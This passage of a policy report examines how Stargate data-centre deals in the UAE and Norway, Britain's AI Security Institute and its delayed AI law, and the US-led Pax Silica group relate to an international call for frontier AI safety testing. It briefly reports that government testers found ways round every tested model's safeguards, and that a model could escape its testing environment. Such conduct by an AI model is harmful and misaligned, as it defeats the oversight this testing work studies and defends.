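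The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. In *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE has since begun to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground and with air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, and G42 says construction is on schedule.

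The campus has also reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, although OpenAI told Fattah and colleagues that it was making good progress on its "infrastructure and adoption priorities" in the country.

The UAE is also adopting OpenAI's models. On 2 November 2026, six weeks after the Call, the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership to use the models in planning oil production, logistics and business decisions, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, agreed to use them for investment analysis. The Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI also launched a "Machine-Readable Government" initiative to convert regulations and administrative procedures into a form that AI systems can process. It already has a pilot in food-import regulation.

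These agreements could matter more to a safety coalition than the data centre because they tie the government's own work to OpenAI's models. But they were only weeks old at the end of the year, which is too soon to expect an effect on policy.

### What the UAE did on safety

Ten weeks after the export rule, the UAE's foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, signed the Call. Washington stayed out of the Call, but the UAE's ties to Washington, including its membership in Pax Silica, did not keep it from publicly demanding mandatory testing and independent evaluation of models. There is no public sign that Washington or OpenAI tried to stop the UAE from signing.

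However, signing required little of the UAE. The Call does not oblige it to test anything at the campus, and a state that wanted to please both sides would have done the same. The UAE did not sign the Paris call in November, but neither did fourteen of the Call's other launch signatories, so its absence is weak evidence of anything.

No published evidence shows that the Stargate deal changed the Emirati position on frontier AI safety in either direction.

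### Norway

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 as its first European data-centre project under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* lists two partners, neither of which is a government. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power, would design and build the site near Narvik, in the far north, and own it jointly with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. The partners planned 230 MW of capacity, hoped to add another 290 MW and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

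OpenAI's own commitment was weak. It welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" (a customer that takes part of what a facility produces), which expressed interest but left it free to withdraw.

Norway mainly contributed its location, which offered cheap hydropower and a cool climate. OpenAI mentioned no public money and no Norwegian investment in Stargate abroad, even though its general terms ask partner states to invest. The benefits it described for Norway were also loosely defined. Aker and Nscale would "work to provide" priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, and surplus capacity could go to users elsewhere in northern Europe. OpenAI promised to talk with officials about AI adoption and Norway's "sovereign AI goals".

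Skadden, the law firm advising Aker, called the site "fully aligned with European regulatory frameworks" in *Aker ASA To Launch AI Facility With Nscale and OpenAI* (2025). The builders' side was thus advertising compliance as an advantage rather than asking for an exemption. But a data centre can follow every European rule on energy and data while running a model that no outsider has tested.

### OpenAI leaves the lease

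OpenAI never finalized an agreement for the Narvik capacity. It had been expected to take about half, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* reported on 15 April 2026 that Microsoft would rent another 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips at the site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment there.

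ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company was still "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get computing power there through Microsoft. The reason OpenAI gave was cost. It had already promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI εγκαταλείπει συμφωνίες και η Microsoft καιροφυλακτεί*, citing CNBC, explains that computing power in Norway could count towards that sum. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused its Stargate project in Britain, citing regulation and energy prices there. It declined to tell ITPro whether similar concerns applied to Norway, where energy is cheaper.

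So OpenAI remains in Narvik only as a customer of Microsoft. This may be why, in September, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still called OpenAI a customer of the data centre.

Construction is also behind schedule. Fenstad reported that the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 MW, less than half the original plan, and expected to finish them in 2027. The first data centre should be ready that year, according to a caption in Valle (2026), *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*. Microsoft's additional chips are due from 2027, so the target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 cannot be met.

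The site's ownership has also changed. In March 2026 Aker and Nscale merged their joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. Nscale has since formed a separate company with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the site, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

Five months after OpenAI gave up its lease plans, Prime Minister Støre launched the Call with Finland's president. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from people at AI companies, and compared the institution he wanted to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Norway then co-hosted the October meeting and signed the Paris call, so it has done more than most signatories to keep the initiative going.

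No published evidence shows that the Stargate project, or OpenAI's partial withdrawal from it, changed Norwegian policy on frontier AI. The timing is consistent with Norway feeling free to lead because OpenAI had already dropped its lease, but other facts weigh against that explanation. OpenAI still expected to use computing power in Norway, and Microsoft, which signed the Paris call itself, had a larger commitment at Narvik than OpenAI ever made. Norway also had reason to fear putting off future investors.

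### A licensed deal and a commercial lease

The UAE's arrangement looks more like the separate deals that could undo a coalition, because its government is involved throughout. State-backed companies build the campus, state funds invest in Stargate, and public bodies use the models. For over a year, the American government also had to approve the chips. An Emirati minister who wanted strict testing would have to argue with colleagues who depend on OpenAI as investors, suppliers and customers.

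The UAE's Stargate deal leaves room for other AI companies. G42 works with both Microsoft and OpenAI, and MGX backs Mistral's data centres. According to Fattah and colleagues, state-backed investors in the region are also significant backers of Anthropic. The supplier Washington wanted to keep out was Huawei. OpenAI has not announced a sole-supplier clause or a ban on sharing test results with other governments.

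In Norway the contracts are between companies. The government did not have to promise Nscale or Microsoft anything about model testing for them to sign a lease, and it can still regulate both. Any pressure on the government is more likely to come through domestic business. Aker now has a large stake in Nscale's success, and Nscale wants to build another data centre of up to 1 GW at Hemnes, further south. There is no published evidence that either company has lobbied against testing rules.

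OpenAI left the Narvik site, but Microsoft took over the space, so Norway lost little. This experience should make Norway less afraid of a tenant's threat to leave, as long as demand for computing power stays high. In a weaker market, Nscale might not have found another tenant, and the government might have had to worry about an empty building.

The UAE would find it harder to replace what it could lose. It can find another American tenant for a data centre, but if Washington stops the supply of chips, every tenant is affected. The export rule of July 2026 reduced that danger by putting the UAE in the same category as longstanding allies such as Norway. The two hosts' formal status is now more similar than it was when OpenAI announced their projects, but the UAE's is much newer and probably easier to take away.

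A state can host or use OpenAI's products and still sign the Call. In its Norwegian announcement, OpenAI mentioned work in the UAE, Norway, Estonia and Britain, and three of the four signed the Call at its launch. Estonia had agreed to put ChatGPT in its secondary schools. Four countries are too few to support a general rule.

### Hosting as a source of influence

A separate deal might even help a coalition. Just Security argues that the July export rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. The rule gives the American government less legal authority over the technology in the Gulf, while companies such as G42 can now host frontier models on Emirati territory. Emirati money adds to this influence, because developers that need investors have reason to listen to them. In July 2026, MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI deals. On this view,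 the UAE's signature on the Call matters more than that of a country with no data centres, because the UAE could ask for independent evaluation as a condition of hosting or funding a developer.

The UAE's best documented success so far is getting chips for itself. It could also use its influence to push for testing, but there is no public record that it has tried. It may also have less influence than the size of its campus suggests. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that the large cloud companies would probably spread their data centres around the world because of the war. Without long-term commitments from them, he warned, the Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". A developer with spare capacity elsewhere can more easily refuse a host's conditions.

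Hosting also gives a government more control over a data center than over the models that run there. Norway could cut the power to Narvik, but OpenAI could run the same model in another country, and inspecting the servers would not show how the model behaves. To test it, Norwegian evaluators would need OpenAI's cooperation or a law that compels it. A host could still make that cooperation a condition for granting something the company wants.

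Norway may soon have such an opportunity. Nscale's project at Hemnes is waiting for grid capacity from Statnett, the national grid operator, and Valle reports that the queue is so full that other applicants would have to drop out first. The government could offer help with sites and power to data centres whose tenants let independent evaluators examine their frontier models. It would probably need new legislation to make this a condition of a grid connection, and Nscale could move the project to a country that asked for less, unless other coalition members had agreed to ask for the same.

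## The United Kingdom: company agreements, safety testing and a delayed AI law

Britain has signed neither the Call nor the Paris call, though it probably tests frontier models more thoroughly than any government that signed either. It has agreements with several of the developers whose models it tests, and it has not yet passed the frontier AI law that its governing party promised in 2024. Because these events span three years, their order gives some evidence of whether the agreements delayed the law.

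### From Bletchley to the Paris refusal

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration calling international cooperation the best way to address the risks of AI. Telecoms.com's *International deal to mitigate AI risks rings a little hollow* (2023) noted few concrete results beyond research funding, a new British AI Safety Institute and a plan to meet again.

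The institute proved the most durable of these. Before the summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised to let it examine their latest advanced models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The promise was voluntary, and Britain passed no law to back it.

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won in July, and in September its government signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, as did the United States and the EU. The Independent's *UK signs first international treaty on artificial intelligence* noted that nobody had yet introduced an AI bill in Parliament.

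In February 2025 France hosted a later summit in the same series. Dozens of countries signed its closing statement, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said it had concerns about national security and "global governance", according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, thought the refusal would reduce the country's standing on AI safety.

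Later that week the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). The new name sounded closer to the Trump administration's language, but the institute kept the work that matters most for frontier models. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its scientists would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or undermine human control, but would not judge bias or free speech. He also said the work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies.

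### The memoranda

That same week, the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. It signed a similar one with OpenAI in July 2025 and agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, in December. OpenAI said its memorandum was meant to explore Britain's infrastructure priorities and speed up the adoption of AI.

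As far as the public record shows, the government did not promise any of the three companies that it would delay or weaken a law on frontier models. The memoranda are not legally binding and mostly concern public-sector deployment, where pressure on policy builds slowly. The government got help adopting AI, and some investment in research may have followed. In February 2026 OpenAI said that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States.

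The companies had promised the institute early access to their models in 2023, before they signed the memoranda, which may have helped to preserve that access. Companies that want contracts with British ministries have a reason to stay on good terms with a British testing body, and the government has a reason not to upset suppliers that could stop cooperating.

### Stargate UK and the Tech Prosperity Deal

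In September 2025, around President Trump's state visit, Britain got two larger agreements, one of them with companies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced a partnership with Nvidia and Nscale, the British data-centre builder also involved at Narvik. OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and the number could grow to 31,000. It aimed to run its models on British soil for work where jurisdiction matters, such as critical public services, finance and national security.

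The other was the Tech Prosperity Deal between the two governments, a non-binding memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. Its aims include joint AI research, exports of data centres and AI models, aligned policy and jointly developed AI standards, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, the cloud company CoreWeave and others pledged to invest £31 billion alongside the deal.

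Of everything Britain signed in this period, the policy and standards clauses in its deal with the United States were the most relevant to a safety coalition. Washington could in principle have used them to argue against a British testing law, but they had little time to take effect before the United States suspended the deal in December 2025.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work could resume. According to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*, American officials were frustrated that Britain would not change its rules on food and industrial goods. Kirkwood also lists online safety law and digital taxes among the disputes. None of these accounts mentions frontier AI testing.

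The deal has only partly recovered. In February 2026, officials from both countries resumed talks on civil nuclear power and a joint fusion summit, according to Reuters' *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, summarising the same Financial Times story, reported that the newspaper's sources said the AI and quantum parts were not moving. In late October, Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with no agreement on the digital tax or online safety.

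Stargate UK fared worse, and OpenAI paused it in April 2026. By then nobody had applied for planning permission or begun building new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named (Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*). Apart from energy costs, OpenAI's main objection was to copyright rules. A few weeks earlier, the government had declined to open copyrighted works to AI training after an outcry from musicians and other artists.

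Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was also probably limiting its risks before selling shares to the public, and that it might be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the complaint about regulation "laughable", since other European countries have similar copyright problems. OpenAI told ITPro that it would go ahead with the project when regulation and energy costs allowed, and that it was still carrying out its memorandum on public services (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*).

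There has been no sign of a restart. In October Microsoft also withdrew from an agreement to lease computing capacity from Nscale at a planned data centre in Loughton, north-east of London (AFP's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026)).

If Britain stayed out of the safety coalition to attract data centres, the decision worked badly. Norway launched the Call and kept Microsoft as a tenant at Narvik, while OpenAI and Microsoft both stepped back in Britain. Norway's cheap hydropower probably explains much of the difference, which would mean that the price of electricity mattered more to the companies than a government's position on testing.

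### What the institute sees before release

With access before release, AISI's researchers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons, and they try to get around its safeguards. They report weaknesses to the developer, which can fix them before the public gets the model. The technology department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The testers still found a way round the protections of every system they tested.

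Anthropic's Mythos model shows why the access matters. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an outside laboratory could not have tested it without the company's permission. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. In May a minister told MPs that AISI was one of the only laboratories to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Mythos (Westminster Brief).

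Other countries also benefit from this work because AISI publishes some of its findings. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete without human help was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A government with no testers of its own can use such figures, but it cannot check them or ask about a particular model.

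The companies can still refuse to cooperate. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI can tell ministers that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release.

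The timing of access is also a problem, because a test before public release can come long after a company has begun using the model internally. According to the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia's summary of AISI's November letter to the prime minister, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some at all.

### Why the law is late

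Ministers put off regulating AI in favour of a "comprehensive" bill that might not appear until mid-2026, according to SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy. More than 100 MPs and peers called for faster action on frontier models. A Labour supporter of the law, writing in December 2025, blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of progress (LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*). In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and noted that AISI already had access to recent frontier models before deployment (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). Voluntary access can thus be used to argue against legislating quickly.

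Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was also struggling in October to agree how far the law should go and which risks it should cover.

Critics suspect that American influence contributed to the delay. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. This report is the most direct evidence that Washington affected the law, but it describes ministers adjusting to what they thought Washington wanted, not responding to a demand.

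Documented American pressure on Britain has concerned other rules. In February 2025 the White House warned all countries that it would impose tariffs in response to taxes and regulations that discriminated against American companies. Washington has since threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. In August 2026 British ministers said they were willing to discuss Britain's, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Kirkwood reports that the tax remains in force and that the government would replace it only with a global solution.

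A law aimed at "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models would apply mostly to American firms, so ministers could reasonably expect the same threat against it. They may have anticipated the threat without anyone making it. Proving that would take cabinet papers or testimony from ministers, and neither is public.

The evidence that AI companies held back the bill is weaker still. Kirkwood notes that critics accused the Starmer government of giving too much weight to large technology firms when it consulted on policy, but OpenAI's known complaint concerned copyright. The Guardian reported the delay in February 2025, months before the OpenAI memorandum, Stargate UK and the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States. The government also did not hurry to legislate after the Tech Prosperity Deal stalled and OpenAI paused Stargate UK. This suggests that the deals were not the main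 cause, although ministers who hoped to revive the Tech Prosperity Deal would have had a reason to be careful.

### Outside the Call

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He gave his first speech to the UN General Assembly the day after the Call's launch and committed Britain to leading work towards a global agreement on AI. Before meeting Trump, he said he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more guardrails, and that he wanted to assure the president of this (Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). That week Britain and the United States also announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)).

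Darren Jones, a Cabinet minister under Starmer, gave the clearest account of how access might have kept Britain from signing the Call. He wrote on X that the country had "special access" to American models through AISI, and that this was partly why the government would want to "remain in lock step" with Washington. He was interpreting his successors' motives rather than reporting a decision. He also saw no reason Britain could not sign, and suggested it offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the Call.

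Britain's signatures closely match those of the United States. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe treaty, and both stayed out of the 2025 Paris statement, the Call and the November 2026 Paris call. This is consistent with Jones' account. But France also stayed out of the Call at its launch, and nobody attributes that to deference to Washington. A government that wants to lead its own negotiations may prefer not to join another's.

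No report or official statement from the autumn shows that Britain has since signed the Call. Britain's October statement with Canada on AI security mentions that Canada's prime minister signed the Call, but for Burnham it mentions only his UN commitment (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*). On 12 November Narayan signed a statement with Norway on sharing testing methods, cooperating on computing infrastructure and making the two countries' AI governance initiatives reinforce each other (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That statement does not mention the Call, although Norway's government had launched it.

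### The October plans and the G20

While it stayed out of the Call, the government began to consider powers that the Call's signatories have not promised to adopt. Narayan announced that the government would look at how to require companies by law to report serious AI incidents, according to *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) by Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute. The institute argued that Britain should help coordinate other middle powers.

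In mid-October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). If Parliament passes it in that form, AISI's access could rest on law rather than goodwill. Downing Street promised on 1 December to pass the bill, but its summary covered essential services, data centres and cyberattack reporting, and did not mention powers to test frontier models. The Commons committee has gone further, calling for a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator, distinct from AISI, that could pause training or prohibit a release (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

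Burnham turned his attention to AI only recently. The Financial Times judged that it had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him in July, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In late November a cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, also wrote to warn him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

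On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that bad actors should be kept from using AI dangerously. These aims overlap heavily with those of the Call. He also offered other countries AISI's expertise. The latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

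Unlike the Call's signatories, the G20 includes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. But it usually works by consensus, so a government that wants no rules can block them, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long.

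### Hollowing out or another route

Britain never joined the Call or the Paris call, so it could only have broken earlier promises. At Bletchley it committed to cooperating on AI safety, and it has kept that commitment by building and funding AISI. The AP found that AISI's American counterpart has a budget about an eighth the size.

The promised law is a better candidate for hollowing out. Labour has not formally dropped the promise, but it has governed for more than two years without a bill of the kind it described. Voluntary testing served as a substitute and produced real results, but it is weakest when a company refuses to cooperate, which is when a law would matter. The delay has therefore partly hollowed out a promise to British voters. The deals may have contributed by making ministers cautious, but the available evidence points at least as strongly to other priorities and to disagreement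 within the government.

Britain's absence is the larger loss for the other states. AISI is the kind of trusted evaluator the Call asks for, and a coalition that included it could offer companies one well-staffed body to deal with instead of twenty inexperienced ones. Private access reduces Britain's need for such a coalition. Through its agreements with Canada and Norway, Britain shares some of AISI's expertise with states that signed the Call, though on terms that Britain sets with each of them.

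Washington can use its objections to British digital rules and the stalled technology deal as leverage in talks with Britain. If ministers dropped or narrowed the proposed testing powers during those talks, and the AI part of the deal then resumed, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that American influence limits British AI regulation.

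## Pax Silica and the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models abroad

Britain negotiated its technology deal with Washington alone, but since December 2025 the United States has also offered its partners a group, Pax Silica, which states join by endorsing a short common text. It covers the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The State Department runs it, and its main promoter is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the founding declaration with him on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). By the end of June the group had 24 member countries as well as the EU.

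Several of these states signed the Call a few months later. If its commitments conflicted with those of Pax Silica, these states would already be breaking one or the other. Even if the commitments are compatible, Pax Silica could weaken the Call because Washington can give Pax Silica members benefits or withdraw them.

### A group instead of a contract

A data-centre contract gives a state a specific benefit, while membership of Pax Silica gives it the standing of a "trusted partner" and a place in whatever projects the State Department starts. At the second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Helberg called the group "an action platform" and announced two such projects, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit*. Pax Pass, with $50 million in American foreign aid, is meant to speed valuable AI goods through Panama by checking and approving shipments in advance. Foundry School,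 a partnership with Stanford University, will train engineers and manufacturing managers.

Neither project would persuade a government to give up a safety rule. The hope of easier access to American chips and models is probably a bigger attraction. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, as published by the Government of Lithuania, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and they list frontier foundation models among the areas for cooperation. The declaration is not binding, and the signatories promise only to try to provide this access.

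The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is the commercial side of this offer. Helberg has called it "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative", according to New India Abroad. The Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to assemble packages of chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications, and federal agencies can support approved packages with loans and other finance. A state that buys everything from one consortium will find it harder to replace a single part later. The executive order requires every package to comply with American export controls, so the programme gives a buyer no protection if Washington tightens them.

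A government can easily sign both the Call and a Pax Silica text, because signing either requires very little. But Norway and Finland have only goodwill to offer or withhold, whereas the United States controls chips and models that other members need. A state would lose almost nothing by neglecting the Call but might lose a great deal by falling out with Washington. That risk works much like a penalty for leaving Pax Silica, even though its texts contain none.

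Bean defends the group in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but notes that critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Members can refuse particular American requests. The Philippines joined in April 2026 and is planning an industrial zone under the initiative. In May Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said his government had refused Washington's requests for American law to apply in the zone and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied having sought immunity. The Philippines remained a member.

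### Agreements with Japan, South Korea and India

Washington has separate technology agreements with some members. In October 2025, a month after the Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain, it signed similar memoranda with Japan and South Korea. Both are non-binding and include "pro-innovation" AI policy as a subject for cooperation.

India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026. At the ceremony, Helberg said that the two countries were affirming a pro-innovation approach to AI and that their partnership would counter efforts to constrain technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). About a week later, he said that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad. He was probably referring more to the EU's digital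 rules than to any Indian law.

The term "pro-innovation" is too vague to rule out a testing law. In 2023, Britain both published a policy paper titled "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" and founded its AI Safety Institute.

Still, Mesazhi's Albanian report *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* notes that South Korea stayed out of the Call at its launch, as did Britain, Japan and India. American pressure could explain this, but France stayed out without having such a memorandum with Washington, and the UAE signed despite its "AI Acceleration Partnership" with the United States. The states with large AI industries, with which Washington most wants agreements, may have had their own reasons not to sign.

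### Regulation in the Pax Silica texts

The founding declaration has no clause on regulating AI, but the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 governments endorsed on 25 June 2026, has one. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, under the heading "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", the governments "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment". They also aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation" and lets companies and citizens "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

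The signatories do not promise to repeal or refuse any rule. Helberg described the statement in stronger terms, saying that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) went further, summarising the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". A government that wants mandatory testing can accept the statement while rejecting MLex's summary of it.

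States joined the statement quickly. When Bulgaria's government approved joining in the autumn, 54 states had already done so, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain (full text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to set up working groups. The body of the declaration doesn't cover how states should regulate AI, but the State Department proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and another on security and resilience.

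The signatories use the term "super intelligence", which has been the American government's official name for AI since Trump signed an executive order to rename it, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. A footnote adds that for some participants the phrase refers to artificial intelligence, evidently because they did not want to adopt Washington's vocabulary.

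The Call and the Pax Silica texts do not conflict in their wording. A government can argue that independent testing is how a model becomes "secure and trusted". Singapore has signed both sets of texts. Prime Minister Wong explained his support for the Call by saying Singapore wanted to benefit from AI but also had to guard against cross-border risks, according to The Straits Times.

The difference in emphasis could still lead to a dispute over a particular law. Suppose a member drafted a bill that delayed an American model for three months of testing. Washington could object in the working group on policy frameworks that the bill was not pro-growth. It would have a text to cite but no legal claim, and the member could cite the Call in reply.

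Sharing incident reports might be harder to reconcile with the American texts. The San Francisco Declaration counts software and "knowledge" essential to AI supply chains as sensitive if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks. A detailed account of how a model escaped its testing environment could fit that description. Australia, Singapore and the UAE would then have to decide how much of it to share with Kenya or South Africa, which signed the Call but do not belong to Pax Silica.

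Helberg's views on international bodies are further from the Call than anything the members have signed. He told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would "shape" an American alternative to initiatives such as the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, according to Brussels Report. Hindustan Times reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has welcomed the Call's proposal for a new institution. A government can take part in both, but ministries have a limited number of officials who understand frontier models, and the American group has a budget.

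### States in both groups

Eight of the twenty states that signed the Call on 21 September 2026 belong to Pax Silica, and the Commission signed both the Call and Pax Silica for the EU. The table lists them with Estonia, an observer.

| Signatory of the Call | Joined Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12 December 2025 | Signed |
| Singapore | 12 December 2025 | Signed |
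| Netherlands | 17 December 2025, at first without signing | Expected to sign later |
| United Arab Emirates | 14 January 2026 | Signed |
| Finland | 16 April 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| Norway | 6 May 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| Germany | 23 June 2026 | Expected to sign later |
| European Commission, for the EU | 23 June 2026 | Expected to sign later |
| Kazakhstan | Late June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
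| Estonia | Late June 2026, as an observer | Not among the first ten |

The overlap is probably larger than this, because some of the nine countries that signed the Call after its launch may be Pax Silica members. The June statement on AI opportunity has many signatories outside the group.

Members of Pax Silica were more likely than other states to sign the Call. By September the group had 25 member states besides the United States, and eight of them (32%) signed at the launch. Of the 167 other UN members, 12 (7%) did. Richer states with an interest in technology tend to join both, so these figures do not show that Pax Silica encouraged states to demand safety rules. But they make it unlikely that membership alone keeps a state from signing.

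The order of events supports the same conclusion. All eight had joined the American group before they signed the Call. They signed it even though Trump, as The Jakarta Post reported, had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Perhaps they judged that Washington would not punish them for signing a non-binding text, and so far it seems not to have done so.

Only three of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco had signed the Call at its launch. The invitations explain much of this small overlap, so it isn't necessarily a sign of a split between an inner group loyal to Washington and a more independent outer one. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", and all ten signatories had joined Pax Silica by February 2026, before Finland and Norway. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the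 Netherlands and the Commission to sign a week later.

Pax Silica also does not require its members to stay out of rival groups. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China leads.

### How the EU joined

The EU signed on 23 June 2026 after "months of internal deliberations", according to MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026). Germany and Greece signed the same day, ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reported. Sweden and Finland had been members for months by then. European states had thus begun to join one at a time before the EU had settled on a common answer, much as the five states in the earlier example dealt with the firm in turn, though the European states gave up far less. Once Finland had joined, a refusal by the Commission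 would only have kept the EU out of discussions that some of its own members were attending.

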